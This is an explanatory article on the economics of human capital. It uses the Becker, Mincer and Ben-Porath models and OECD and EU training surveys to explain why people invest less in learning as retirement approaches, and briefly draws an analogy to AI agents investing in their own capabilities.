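# Why investment in learning falls as the remaining horizon shrinks, in people and in AI agents

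## Learning as an investment with a payback period

Human capital is the economists' term for the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can produce or earn, such as a welder's training or a nurse's knowledge of drug doses. Economists treat it as a stock, like a factory's machinery. People spend time and money to build it up, it wears out, and it yields a return only while its owner uses it. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, defined investing in it as any activity that raises future real income by embedding resources in people, which includes medical care and vitamins as well as schooling and training on the job.

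People make most of their investments in learning when they are young. Ben-Porath (1967) argued in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* that they do so mainly because they then have longer to collect the returns. A bookkeeper who retires at 65 can use a new accounting system for forty years if she learns it at 25, but for only four if she learns it at 61. The horizon is the time left to collect these returns. On this account, people learn less as the horizon shrinks because they have less time to recoup what they invest in each new skill.

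### What learning costs and how long it pays

Opportunity cost, the earnings or output a person gives up while learning, is often larger than the fee. In *Is College Still Worth It?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculated both for an American college degree. Four years of tuition, books and supplies cost the average student about $30,000 after grants, while a typical high-school graduate earns $150,000 in the first four years of work. Abel and Deitz left out room and board because students would have to pay for food and housing anyway.

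The same cost arises inside a firm. Becker measured it as the difference between what a trainee could have produced during the training time and what the trainee did produce. Learning therefore costs more for people who would otherwise produce more, so an afternoon in a classroom costs far more for a surgeon than for a school-leaver.

Depreciation is the rate at which skills fade or go out of date. Someone who learned French at school and never spoke it again has lost much of it by forty. A mechanic may remember everything he learned about carburettors, but few new cars have one. Ben-Porath represented both kinds of loss with a single fixed rate of deterioration, and showed that a higher rate reduces investment exactly as a higher interest rate does.

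Discounting accounts for the interest money could earn in the meantime. A person who puts 952 into a savings account at 5% has about 1,000 a year later, so a promise of 1,000 in a year's time is worth about 952 today. At the same rate, 1,000 in ten years is worth 614 today, and 1,000 in thirty years is worth 231. The 5% is the discount rate, which sets how much less later returns count than earlier ones. The right rate for education is probably higher than for a savings account. Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, pointed out that nobody can sell their human capital and it makes poor collateral for a loan, so a sensible investor would want a higher return for tying money up in it.

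The horizon for most work skills ends at retirement, but emigration or a change of trade can also end it. Becker borrowed an example from the economist George Stigler, that tourists have less reason than residents to learn what a town's shops offer, because they will soon leave. Conscripts likewise have less reason than career soldiers to master purely military skills. The horizon in these cases doesn't depend on age, so a 70-year-old resident may get far more use out of the local bus map than a 20-year-old tourist. Becker found the same calculation in a children's book about animals, whose author justified ten years of schooling for working elephants, at nearly $5,000 each, by the length of their useful lives.

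### A course that costs 5,000

Suppose a course costs 5,000 in fees and lost wages, and raises a worker's earnings by 1,000 a year, paid at the end of each year, until retirement. The skill does not fade. One worker has 30 years left before retirement and another has 4.

| | 30 years left | 4 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings, undiscounted | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Gain after the cost of 5,000 | +25,000 | −1,000 |
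| Extra earnings, discounted at 5% | 15,372 | 3,546 |
| Gain after the cost of 5,000 | +10,372 | −1,454 |

The older worker never gets the money back, with or without discounting. For the younger worker, discounting removes more than half of the gain, but the course is still well worth taking. The course breaks even after five years of use without discounting, and after nearly six at a 5% discount rate.

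The discounted figures come from the formula (1,000 ÷ 0.05) × (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ), which gives the value today of the extra earnings with n years left to work. The first part, 20,000, is what the course would be worth to somebody who worked for ever. The second part adjusts for the number of working years left, so the value falls slowly at first and faster as retirement approaches. Going from 40 years left to 30 takes about 1,800 off the value of the course. The next decade takes off 2,900, the one after that takes off 4,700, and the last ten years before retirement take off the remaining 7,700.

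Becker used the same formula to find the rate of return, the discount rate at which an investment just breaks even. The course in the example would return 20% a year to a worker who never retired, 19.9% to one with 30 years left and about 15% to one with 10. Similarly, Becker estimated that the average return on American college education would have been only slightly higher if graduates had worked for ever. The end of working life has a greater effect on investments that people make after about the age of forty. So a shorter horizon is only a weak reason for a 35-year-old to learn less than a 25-year-old. If both retire at 65, the course is worth about 10% less to the older worker.

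Depreciation narrows the gap between what a course is worth to young and old workers. If the extra pay shrinks by 5% a year as the skill fades, the course's value falls from 15,400 to about 9,500 for the worker with 30 years left, but only from about 3,500 to 3,300 for the worker with 4 years left. A course that went completely out of date in two years would be worth the same to both, and neither should pay 5,000 for it.

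The value of one more unit of human capital is the discounted extra earnings it will bring before the horizon ends. Ben-Porath's equations describe how this value changes over a lifetime. Workers choose among many courses at different prices, and as the value of a given gain in skill falls, fewer courses are worth their price. The theory therefore predicts that learning declines gradually rather than stopping suddenly at a particular age.

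### How economists came to count schooling as investment

Adam Smith compared a worker with an expensive education to an expensive machine in *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, a part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that the worker's extra wages must repay the cost of the education, with ordinary profits, "in a reasonable time", given how uncertain the length of human life is. His argument already includes a payback period and an allowance for the risk that the worker dies before it ends.

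For most of the next two centuries, economists made little systematic use of the idea. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets took it up in 1945 in a study of American professionals' earnings, and Mincer (1958) generalised their method in *Investment in Human Capital and Personal Income Distribution* to explain why incomes are so unequal. His model assumes that people have identical ability and can enter any occupation. Each year of training delays their earnings by a year and, in the simplest version, also shortens their earning life by a year. People will therefore enter occupations that require more training only if higher pay makes up for the delay.

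The shorter the horizon, the more training must raise pay to be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 4%, Mincer's formula implies that four years of training must raise annual pay by about 21% if training and work together span 50 years. If they span only 20 years, the figure is about 37%, because the worker has less time to recoup the same cost.

In *The Production of Human Capital and the Lifecycle of Earnings*, Mincer (1994) described two puzzles that had revived the concept of human capital in the late 1950s. Economists trying to account for economic growth kept finding a large residual that measured inputs did not explain. American data also showed that differences in pay from work made up the largest part of income inequality. Differences in skill offered a possible explanation for both.

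Becker began with a plan to estimate the money return on high school and college in the United States, which grew into a general theory. In 1962 Becker listed eight facts that the theory could explain together, including that younger people change jobs more often and get more schooling and training than older people. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, the 1992 Nobel lecture in economics, Becker recalled that critics had thought the term "human capital" demeaning because it treated people as machines. Becker hesitated for a long time before using it as the title of the 1964 book, and added a long subtitle as a hedge.

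Becker and Mincer had explained why people want skills and why they want them early. Ben-Porath added the cost of producing those skills, which mainly requires a person's own time and existing abilities. Including this cost let Ben-Porath derive a path of investment over a whole life.

### The pattern and its possible causes

Participation in job-related learning falls with age. The OECD's *Who is missing out?* reports results from a 2023 survey of adults in OECD countries, a group of mostly wealthy economies. In the previous twelve months, 51% of those aged 25 to 34 had taken part in such learning, compared with 43% of those aged 35 to 54 and 26% of those aged 55 to 65. These figures cannot establish that the shrinking horizon causes the decline. The OECD mentions the longer payoff of early investments as one reason for the gap, but also notes that older adults are more established in their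 jobs and have other priorities competing for their time.

Young people may invest more in learning because they are keener to learn and quicker to absorb new ideas, or because they have fewer family duties, parents who support them, or less attachment to a routine. Becker knew these explanations, but argued that the young would have a greater incentive to invest even if age didn't change any of this. The course example supports his argument, though it shows only that a shrinking horizon is enough to produce some decline in learning, not how much of the actual decline it produces.

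The horizon effect is one of three economic reasons for learning early that Mincer (1974), in *Individual Acquisition of Earning Power*, drew from Becker's work. It means that later investments pay off over fewer years. The second reason is that delaying a profitable investment also delays the gain, which makes it worth less today. The third is that people's time becomes more valuable as they acquire skills, so each hour of study costs them more in lost earnings.

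Delaying an investment in learning would reduce the gain from it even if the horizon never shrank. Becker imagined an 18-year-old who can invest $100 at any age and receive $10 a year forever after, while money elsewhere earns 5%. Investing immediately brings a net gain worth $100 at age 18, and waiting five years cuts that to about $78.

In Ben-Porath's model, if the cost of producing skills stayed fixed over a lifetime, the shrinking horizon would account for the whole decline in investment after full-time schooling ends. Ben-Porath tested this in 1970 and, as Mincer reports, found that investment falls faster than the horizon alone would predict, probably because learning becomes more expensive with age. Attributing the whole decline to the shrinking horizon will therefore overstate the horizon's effect.

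Becker proposed testing the investment explanation against the others by comparing skills that become obsolete at different rates. If a skill stays useful for only two years, a worker of 30 and a worker of 55 get the same return from it, and only those within two years of retirement get less. If it stays useful for thirty years, the younger worker gets much more. So if payback time drives the pattern, the gap in learning between young and old should be wide for lasting skills and narrow for short-lived ones. Explanations based on energy, curiosity or family duties don't predict that difference. One weakness of the test is that skills that date quickly often involve new technology, which older workers may find harder to learn for reasons unrelated to payback.

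Employers complicate things further because they decide on and pay for much of the training that adults receive. A firm that pays to train a worker cares about how long that worker will stay, which is a different horizon from the worker's own. A firm may also pass over older staff out of prejudice, and in a survey this would look the same as workers choosing not to train. The clearest evidence comes from cases in which the horizon changes while age stays the same, as when a new law makes people of 55 work several years longer than they had planned.

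An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, may face the same calculation. It could spend time or computing power on improving its abilities before using them, and its goal might count outcomes over the next hour or over many decades. If the reasoning carries over, an agent whose goal ends soon should invest less in its own cognition, just as the worker with four years left should skip the course.

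## The Ben-Porath model step by step

In Ben-Porath's 1967 model, a person knows the date, T, when their working life will end. At every moment they divide a fixed amount of time between earning and learning. They can borrow without limit at an interest rate r, and the model leaves out leisure, any enjoyment of learning, and uncertainty. Their only aim is to maximize discounted lifetime earnings, net of the costs of learning.

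### How people produce skill

The person owns a stock of human capital, K. Employers pay a₀ a year for the use of each unit, so someone who only works earns a₀K. The person can instead put a fraction s of the stock into learning. If work and learning never overlap, s is simply the share of time that goes into learning. Learning also takes purchased inputs, D, such as tuition and books. The amount of new skill per year, Q, is

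Q = β₀ × (sK)^β₁ × D^β₂

Here β₀ measures how much a person learns from given inputs, while β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly learning responds to the person's own time and to purchases. Ben-Porath assumed that β₁ and β₂ add up to less than 1, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles the learning. A student who doubles both her study time and her spending learns 41% more if the sum is 0.5, and 74% more if it is 0.8.

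Skills also depreciate at a rate δ, so the stock changes each year by

change in K = Q − δK

With 5% depreciation, someone with 100 units of skill has to produce five new units a year just to stay level.

The cost of learning is the lost earnings, a₀sK, plus the price of the purchased inputs. The person's decision depends on the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit of skill in the same year. It starts at zero and rises with the pace of learning. Learning twice as fast doubles the marginal cost when β₁ + β₂ is 0.5, but raises it by only 19% when the sum is 0.8. Because each unit of skill costs more when people learn faster, they have a reason to spread learning over many years.

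Once full-time education is over, the marginal cost doesn't depend on how skilled the person already is. An engineer who earns twice as much as a trainee gives up twice as much for each hour of study, but in the model she needs half as many hours to gain the same skill, so the two effects cancel out. This follows from an assumption economists call neutrality, which is that skill raises a person's power to learn and their power to earn in equal proportion.

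### How much learning is worth its cost

One more unit of skill at time t brings a₀ a year, less whatever depreciation removes, until T. Its discounted value is

P(t) = a₀/(r + δ) × [1 − e^(−(r+δ)(T−t))]

The formula has the same form as the one for the 5,000 course, with depreciation added to the interest rate. The term in brackets is the unit's value as a fraction of what it would be worth with no end date.

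The person should keep learning until the marginal cost reaches P(t). If another unit of skill would cost 8,000 this year and bring in 10,000 over the rest of a career, it is worth having. If it would cost 11,000, the person has already gone too far. As T approaches, the cost of each unit stays where it was while its value falls, so the person stops at a lower Q each year. Setting the two equal gives

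Q = N × [1 − e^(−(r+δ)(T−t))]^((β₁+β₂)/(1−β₁−β₂))

where N is the constant amount that the same person would learn each year if there were no end date.

If learning takes only time, a rise in the level of pay, a₀, raises the value of skill and the earnings given up to study in the same proportion, so Q stays the same. If learning also involves fees, higher pay encourages it because the fees are smaller relative to the return. The length of the horizon affects Q in both cases, because it changes the value of skill but not the cost of acquiring it.

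### From full-time study to the last day of work

A young child has a long horizon and few skills. Suppose cost and value alone would justify putting 50 units of skill into learning. A child with only 10 units can't do that even by studying all day, so s equals 1 and the child earns nothing. The child can then learn faster only by buying more teaching, and the cost of extra learning climbs more steeply. A unit of skill is also worth more than P(t) at this stage, because it makes the next lessons cheaper. Learning can therefore increase with age during full-time education as the stock of skill grows.

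Full-time study ends once the stock is large enough to supply all the learning worth doing, at about 50 units in this example. *Human Capital Accumulation and Earnings Dynamics over the Life Cycle* (García and Heckman, 2023) derives the length of full-time study for a simple version of the model with no depreciation, no fees and no end date. In one of its examples, full-time study lasts just over 19 years at an interest rate of 5% and 16 years at 6%. It is shorter for people who start with more skill and longer for people who learn faster.

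Parents make most of the decisions in these early years, and their horizon may differ from the child's. Ben-Porath noted that if parents counted only the years the child would live in their household, they would invest less and the child would start work earlier.

After full-time study, a person spends a long period both working and learning. Their pay rises because they have more skill and because they spend less of their time learning. Late in a career, the drop in learning time hides some of the decline in productive capacity. If skills depreciate, this capacity peaks before pay does.

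Learning stops at T, when a unit of skill is worth nothing. The model implies some learning right up to then, because the first small piece of learning in any year costs almost nothing. Real skills often have to be learned in larger blocks. The economist Lester Thurow, commenting on Ben-Porath's later work, gave the example of electricians, who must learn most of their trade before they can practise it at all. Nobody would start that training two years before retiring, so for large qualifications the real cut-off should come well before T.

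### The same horizon can matter a little or a lot

Suppose interest and depreciation add up to 8% a year, and one unit of skill raises pay by 1,000 a year. Someone who worked forever would value that unit at 12,500. The last two columns of the table show the amount learned in a year as a percentage of what the same person would learn with no end date.

| Years left | Bracket | Value of a unit of skill | Learning if β₁ + β₂ = 0.5 | Learning if β₁ + β₂ = 0.8 |
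|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.96 | 12,000 | 96% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 10,000 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 6,900 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 4,100 | 33% | 1% |

Learning is proportional to the bracket when the sum is 0.5, and to the bracket's fourth power when the sum is 0.8. A worker with ten years left therefore does a little over half as much learning as someone with no end date if the sum is 0.5, but less than a tenth as much if it is 0.8, even though the horizon and the value of skill are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the marginal cost of learning. With a sum of 0.8, it barely rises with the pace of learning, so the worker has to cut back a long way before it falls to match a lower value of skill.

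Time and money spent on learning fall faster than the learning itself, because people give up the least productive hours first. With ten years left, spending is 30% of its level with an unlimited horizon if the sum is 0.5, and 5% if the sum is 0.8.

If β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, investment stops abruptly instead of declining gradually. Each unit of skill costs the same however fast the person learns, up to the limit of full-time study. If that cost is 10,000, the person in the table should study full time until 20 years before retirement, then stop. García and Heckman's formula implies that, in this case, each extra year before T adds a whole year of education.

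Ben-Porath rejected this version as unrealistic because people keep learning while they work. But he showed that a generation of people who fit it, and who differed in how well they learned, could have a smoothly rising average wage. By the same reasoning, average learning could fall gradually with age even if each person stopped suddenly, as long as they stopped at different ages.

### A fixed end, no end, and a risk of ending

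With no end date, the bracket always equals 1, and the person learns the same amount every year after full-time study ends. García and Heckman show that pay then rises by the same amount each year if skills don't depreciate.

A third possibility is that a career has no fixed end but might stop at any time, for instance because the industry closes down and the skill loses all its value. Suppose the risk is h a year and never changes. Ben-Porath's model has no such risk, but a constant one enters the formula just as depreciation does, by adding to the interest rate. For someone who cares about expected earnings, a unit of skill is worth a₀/(r + δ + h). Using the same figures as before, the three cases look like this:

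| Value of a unit of skill | Now | After 20 years | After 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain end, 40 years from now | 12,000 | 10,000 | 4,100 |
| No end | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| 5% risk of ending each year | 7,700 | 7,700 | 7,700 |

Only the fixed end date makes investment fall over time. A constant risk lowers investment from the start, but someone who has survived that risk for 35 years has the same prospects as a beginner, and so the same reason to learn.

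The reduction can still be large. If a career has a 5% risk of ending each year, it lasts 20 more years on average, but a unit of skill is worth only as much as it would be if 12 more years were guaranteed. This is because discounting makes distant years worth less, so the extra years in an unusually long career don't make up for the years lost when a career ends early.

Human careers mix these cases. Most people expect to retire at around a certain age without knowing exactly when, and their risk of death or illness rises as they get older, which also lowers the value of skill. Fan, Seshadri and Taber (2023), in *Estimation of a Life-Cycle Model with Human Capital, Labor Supply, and Retirement*, point out that uncertainty about the retirement date always leaves workers some reason to invest, because they may work longer than they expect.

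Even with no end date, people can spend fewer hours learning as their skill grows. In the earlier example, someone who needs to put 50 units of skill into learning must study full time with a stock of 50, but only half the time with a stock of 100. In one of García and Heckman's examples, the share of time spent learning halves in the ten years after full-time study ends, although the person will never retire and gains as much skill each year as before. So a fall in study hours with age is weak evidence for the horizon effect on its own.

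### When skill changes the cost of learning

Neutrality, which leaves the shrinking horizon as the only cause of the decline after full-time education, is a strong assumption. A surgeon earns far more per hour than she did as a student, but she may not pick up Spanish any faster. Ben-Porath therefore also wrote a more general version, in which time and skill have separate exponents:

Q = β₀ × s^γ₁ × K^γ₂ × D^β₂

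If γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, neutrality holds. If γ₂ is smaller, skill raises people's earnings more than it helps them learn, so learning costs more in lost pay as they gain skill. In the extreme case where γ₂ is zero and learning needs only time, a worker whose skill doubles between 25 and 45 gives up twice as much pay for the same lesson. Over those twenty years, the approach of retirement at 65 lowers P(t) by only 17% at the 8% rate. In the first half of a career, the rising cost of time could easily matter more than the shrinking horizon.

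If γ₂ is larger than γ₁, learning gets easier with practice, as when a programmer who knows three languages picks up a fourth in a week. Investment can then rise for a while even after full-time education, but diminishing returns and the approaching end date eventually make it fall. Pay over a lifetime follows an S-shape, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2026), in *How do Workers Learn?*, found some evidence in German and American data that on-the-job training increases with experience before it declines, while learning from coworkers declines throughout. The early rise in training fits the idea that learning gets easier with practice, but it may instead occur because employers prefer to train people who have already proved themselves.

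Ben-Porath (1970), in *The Production of Human Capital over Time*, suggested that people first acquire tools for further learning, which is what schools mostly teach, because they still have a great deal to learn. Later, with less learning ahead of them, they benefit more from skills that employers will pay for directly. This shift would make learning decline more steeply than under neutrality.

### Two early tests of neutrality

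Ben-Porath tested neutrality with Mincer's estimates of how much American men spent on training at work in 1958. Under neutrality, spending should fall by a growing percentage each year, and that percentage should grow at roughly the interest rate. The implied interest rates were in the high twenties for men with only elementary schooling, the low twenties for high-school graduates and the high teens for college graduates, all above the returns Mincer had calculated for the same groups (19.3%, 15.1% and 11.5%). The decline also sped up more than expected after the mid-thirties, and investment stopped by the mid-forties. Ben-Porath tentatively rejected neutrality.

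Mincer, who commented on the 1970 paper, compared how fast investment was predicted to decline with how fast it did. The predictions were close for college graduates until about age 40. For the other two groups, the model predicted almost no decline during the years when men were cutting back, and it predicted that they would stop investing nearly two decades later than they did. The model predicts little early decline because, as with the 5,000 course, a far-off retirement hardly changes what learning is worth.

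The model could match the observed decline only if learning had almost constant returns, with β₁ + β₂ in the 1967 model at about 0.99. Mincer thought this was too close to 1, the value at which everyone would do all their learning at the start. At the 8% rate used above, even a value of 0.95 would mean that someone with 20 years left learns only 3% as much as someone with 40. Mincer suggested that skills might depreciate faster in later life, and Thurow suggested that people might become worse at learning.

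The data were a weak basis for any of these conclusions because nobody had measured the training. Mincer had inferred it from the pay of men of different ages in a single year, which can be a poor guide to any one man's career. *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth* (Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues, 2025) shows how much pay growth over a career can differ from the pay gap between ages in one year. Among college-educated American men in 1940, those near the end of their careers earned 63% more than those starting out. But the men who started out in 1940 were earning more than three times their starting pay thirty years later, partly because the whole economy had grown. Ben-Porath recognised that comparing ages within one year might have made investment seem to end too early.

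Heckman (1976), in *Estimates of a Human Capital Production Function Embedded in a Life-Cycle Model*, rejected neutrality more firmly, using the pay and working hours of white college-educated men in the 1970 American census. Neutrality requires the exponents on time and existing skill to be equal, but the estimates were 0.99 for time and −6.69 for skill. Taken literally, the skill exponent means that doubling a man's skill would cut what he learned from an hour of study by about 99%. Heckman was sceptical of such an extreme number. T. Paul Schultz, who commented on the paper, pointed out that the estimates relied on differences in working hours between ages, and these men's hours hardly changed between 27 and 52.

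Neither test gives a usable estimate of how much faster learning falls than the horizon alone would predict.

Heckman also pointed out that when people can choose their working hours, the value of a skill depends on how many hours they will use it, with later hours discounted more. Someone who expects to work more in future than now may therefore have a reason to invest more as they get older, even though retirement is getting closer.

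### Learning by doing

In Ben-Porath's model, people give up pay to learn. In the main rival model, learning by doing, people gain skill by working, without giving up any pay. A baker gets better by baking and can learn less only by working less.

When people learn simply by working, an hour of work earns a wage today and also raises future wages. The gain in future wages shrinks as retirement approaches, so older workers have less reason to put in extra hours, but those who stay in work keep learning whether or not it will pay off. If most learning at work happens this way, a short horizon can reduce it only by reducing how much people work.

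The two models are hard to tell apart because the same job can involve both kinds of learning. Fan and colleagues give the example of a law graduate who takes a low starting salary at a firm because pay there rises steeply later. She may never attend a course, yet she gives up current pay to learn, as in Ben-Porath's model. Ben-Porath allowed for such choices between jobs, but acknowledged that s then no longer matches any time a researcher could observe.

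Blandin (2018), in *Learning by Doing and Ben-Porath*, found one prediction that distinguishes the Ben-Porath model from learning by doing. In the Ben-Porath model, pay grows much faster for some workers than for others early in their careers, but these differences in growth disappear with age because everyone stops investing. Learning by doing doesn't produce this convergence, since workers keep gaining skill for as long as they work.

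Other tests compare people who work the same hours. If learning depended only on hours, their wages should grow at the same rate. Belley (2017) found that the wages of women who would later become mothers grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly than those of other women with the same hours, when average growth was slightly above 6%. These estimates are inconsistent with pure learning by doing. A shorter horizon would produce such a gap, because women who expect to work less in future have less reason to invest, but employers who expected them to leave might also have offered them less training.

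The evidence is mixed. Fan and colleagues describe an earlier study of American tax credits for low-paid parents. In that study, a learning-by-doing model fitted wages better for more educated women, and a model like Ben-Porath's fitted them better for less educated women.

### Estimates that include the decision to retire

Fan and colleagues estimated a modern version of the Ben-Porath model that doesn't assume neutrality and lets people decide when to stop working. They used survey data on about 100,000 American men who had finished high school but not gone further. The men in the model choose each year whether to work, how much of their working time to spend learning, how much to save and when to claim a public pension.

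Between 50 and 65 many men stop working, but the wages of those who continue hardly fall. The estimated model explains this with skills that depreciate rapidly, by 8.7% a year, and learning that steadily declines. The skills of men in work are flat from about 45 to 55 and then decline, while their pay keeps rising until about 55 because they spend more of their time on productive work.

The estimated exponent on learning time is 0.102, far below the 1970s estimates of nearly 1, so the first few hours of learning in a year produce most of the skill that many hours would. With these estimates and a 3% interest rate, Ben-Porath's formula implies that a person with five years left would spend almost 60% less time learning than one with forty years left, but would gain only about 9% less new skill. The model of Fan and colleagues therefore shows significant investment at older ages.

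This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about depreciation, which are hard to check. When Fan and colleagues assumed that skills fade only while people are out of work, the exponent rose to between 0.61 and 0.65. With those values in Ben-Porath's formula, a person with five years left would gain over 90% less new skill than one with forty. However, that version of the model fitted the data much worse.

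Gao, Keane and colleagues, in *The Human Capital Production Function*, found that very different combinations of parameters in the standard Ben-Porath model fit the data almost equally well, so the usual methods can't reliably choose between them. The researchers instead estimated a learning-by-doing model, using a long-running survey of American households.

The estimates by Fan and colleagues depart from neutrality in the same direction as those of the 1970s studies, but by far less. The exponent on existing skill is about half the exponent on time, which implies that doubling a man's skill makes a given gain about 42% more expensive. In a fuller version of the model, with health and part-time work, the increase is about 17%. Rising costs therefore account for some of the decline in learning, in addition to the shorter horizon.

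Letting people choose when to retire also means that retirement plans and investment in learning can affect each other. A man who plans to retire soon has little reason to keep up his skills, and one whose skills have faded has little reason to keep working. If he takes a year off, his skills fade further. A finding that people who plan to retire early also train less would fit either explanation. Fan and colleagues can separate the two by changing only the pension rules in their model. Moving the normal retirement age from 65 to 67 raises these men's lifetime investment in learning by less than 1%.

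## What surveys of adult training show

The latest round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in 2022 and 2023, covered 31 countries and economies. *Staying in the game* (Zakrzewska, 2025) uses the results to compare age groups. A third of 60–65 year-olds had taken part in organised learning in the previous twelve months, compared with more than half of 25–44 year-olds.

The survey covered formal learning, non-formal learning and learning by doing. All three become less common with age, and so does the wish to take a course. Organised learning is formal if it leads to a recognised qualification and takes at least a semester. Other organised learning, from a week of bookkeeping lessons to a one-hour webinar, is non-formal.

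| Share of people who, in 2023, | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| took part in organised learning | over 60% (aged 25–29) | 31% (aged 60–65) |
| took part in non-formal learning, in 23 European countries | 49% (25–54) | 32% (55–65) |
| learned by doing at least once a week (workers only) | 62% (25–29) | 45% (60–65) |
| had training that their employer helped pay for (workers only) | about 35% (30–44) | 25% (60–65) |
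| wanted to train, whether or not they did | about 60% (25–44) | 37% (60–65) |

The top two rows come from Yanatma's *Mind the skills gap*, a Euronews article on the same OECD data, and the rest come from Zakrzewska.

European surveys with different questions show the same pattern. Cedefop's *Adult education and training* (2026), an overview by the EU's agency for vocational training, uses the 2022 Adult Education Survey, in which 25–34 year-olds were almost 1.6 times as likely to have trained as 55–64 year-olds. The OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?* compares that survey with the Survey of Adult Skills and the EU Labour Force Survey. The three surveys give different participation rates, but in all of them participation declines with age in every country.

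### Differences between countries and over time

Participation in training can depend more on country than on age. In Norway, Finland and Denmark, about half of 55–65 year-olds take non-formal courses, which is roughly the European average for people aged 25–54. In Poland, Korea and Slovakia, fewer than a fifth do. Retirement ages in these countries differ by only a few years, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as how employers and governments organise training.

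The age gap in training may have narrowed. The OECD found that 25–34 year-olds were 30 percentage points more likely than 55–65 year-olds to take part in job-related learning in the previous round of its survey, conducted mostly in 2012, and 24 points more likely in 2023. Longer working lives could have narrowed the gap, since many countries have raised their retirement ages. But schooling could also have contributed, since people now reaching 55 had more of it than those who reached 55 a decade ago. In Korea, the gap fell from 33 points to 14, but participation among all adults also dropped by 26 points, which a longer horizon would not explain.

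The comparison is also weak because the OECD changed its questions. In the earlier round, interviewers asked about several types of training one by one. In 2023 they asked a single question about all non-formal learning, and people may forget a short course unless someone prompts them. The OECD's *Where, what and how are adults learning?* therefore urges extreme caution about the trend. It reports that participation fell in more countries than it rose, and that it rose significantly only in Ireland and Estonia.

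In the EU's Adult Education Survey, by contrast, participation rose from 40% to 47% over about a decade. Between 2016 and 2022 it rose in every age group, according to Cedefop, by the most percentage points among 25–34 year-olds and by the largest proportion among 55–64 year-olds. The gap between these two groups therefore widened slightly in percentage points but narrowed in relative terms. *Adult learning in EU climbs sharply but rural areas still lag behind* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports Eurostat's newest figures, which show that in 2025, 13.7% of Europeans aged 25 to 64 had trained in the previous four weeks, up from 10.1% in 2015.

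### A day of safety training counts as much as a degree

Most of the courses in these figures are small investments. The OECD found that 42% of non-formal job-related courses last a day or less, and another 40% last up to a week. Only 4% last longer than a month. The most common subject is health and safety, including first aid, which makes up 18% of the total and at least a quarter in Finland, Ireland, Italy, Norway and Slovakia.

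The law requires much of this training. A warehouse worker who must renew a forklift licence every few years benefits from each course until the next renewal, and needs it as much at 60 as at 30. Becker's reasoning about short-lived skills implies that participation in such courses should hardly depend on age. Counting them with other training therefore makes the age gap in training look smaller than the age gap in real investment.

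Participation rates also don't measure how much time people spend learning. Someone who spent an afternoon on fire safety counts the same as someone who spent the year training as a nurse. So a worker nearing retirement could cut most of his learning time, as Ben-Porath's model predicts, and still count as a participant. Researchers can't calculate total hours from the OECD survey, because people gave the length of only one course.

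Formal learning is a better measure of investment because it takes months or years. About 8% of all adults aged 25 to 65 take part in it, but only 1% of those aged 60 to 65. This decline is much steeper than for non-formal learning, as the horizon account predicts, since a long qualification is worth the effort only if many years remain to use it. But part of the contrast is artificial, because some people in their late twenties are still finishing their first degree, and the OECD cannot separate them from adults who have returned to study.

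### Age, generation and retirement

A single survey compares people from different generations. Someone who was 60 in 2023 left school around 1980, when fewer young people went on to university. Graduates train much more than other adults, so 60-year-olds may train less than 30-year-olds because fewer of them are graduates. Following one generation from survey to survey keeps the year of birth fixed, but the economy changes between surveys, and in this case the questions changed too.

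Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing people who are alike in other ways. In the OECD data, 55–65 year-olds are 25 percentage points less likely than 25–34 year-olds to take part in job-related learning. The gap falls to 19 points between people with similar education and family backgrounds, and to 12 points between workers who also have similar pay and equally skilled jobs. About half of the original gap could therefore come from differences other than age.

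Retirement lowers participation in training even if people still in work train as much as before. In the OECD survey, 43% of employed adults took part in job-related learning, compared with 14% of those neither working nor looking for work. Suppose these rates were the same at every age, and that 90% of 40-year-olds had jobs but only 50% of 62-year-olds did, with the rest out of the labour market. Participation would be 40% at age 40 and about 29% at age 62. This drop fits the theory only in the trivial sense that retirement ends the horizon, and it isn't evidence that people cut back on learning as retirement approaches.

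The share of all adults who receive employer-funded training falls by about half, from 30% at ages 30–44 to 14% at ages 60–65, partly because fewer people in the older group have jobs. Among people with jobs, the share falls by less than a third.

Looking only at people with jobs creates the opposite problem. Zakrzewska found that good readers are more likely to be employed than weak readers with the same education, and this difference is twice as large at ages 55–65 as at 25–34. Weak readers also train less. As they leave work, the remaining older workers are increasingly people who have always trained a lot, so the figures for workers understate how much individuals cut back on training as they age.

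### When the decline begins

Ben-Porath's model predicts a small decline in learning early in a career and a large one near the end. The table below compares his formula with the OECD's rates for job-related learning, with the youngest group set at 100. The formula uses a retirement age of 65 and the same 8% for interest and depreciation as before.

| Age | Participation in the survey | Learning in the model if β₁ + β₂ = 0.5 | Learning in the model if β₁ + β₂ = 0.8 |
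|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 35–54 | 84 | 83 | 51 |
| 55–65 | 51 | 33 | 3 |

With a sum of 0.5, the model closely matches the survey for 35–54 year-olds, but this is partly luck because the survey counts people and the model measures skill. The table mainly shows that little can be concluded from such data, because the model can produce almost any decline.

The shape of the decline is more informative than its size. The share of adults who want to train stays at around 60% until the mid-forties and then drops, which is roughly what a shrinking horizon would cause. Among graduates, participation in non-formal learning stays near 60% from ages 25 to 54 and is still 49% at 60–65, which also fits, at least in that the decline comes late.

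Adults who did not finish upper secondary school fit this explanation less well. Their participation starts low, begins to fall earlier and reaches 9% at 60–65. If they expect to leave work sooner, perhaps because their jobs are physically hard, a shorter horizon could explain some of the difference. But even for someone who stops working at 60, the value of a skill falls by less than 10% between ages 25 and 35 at the 8% discount rate.

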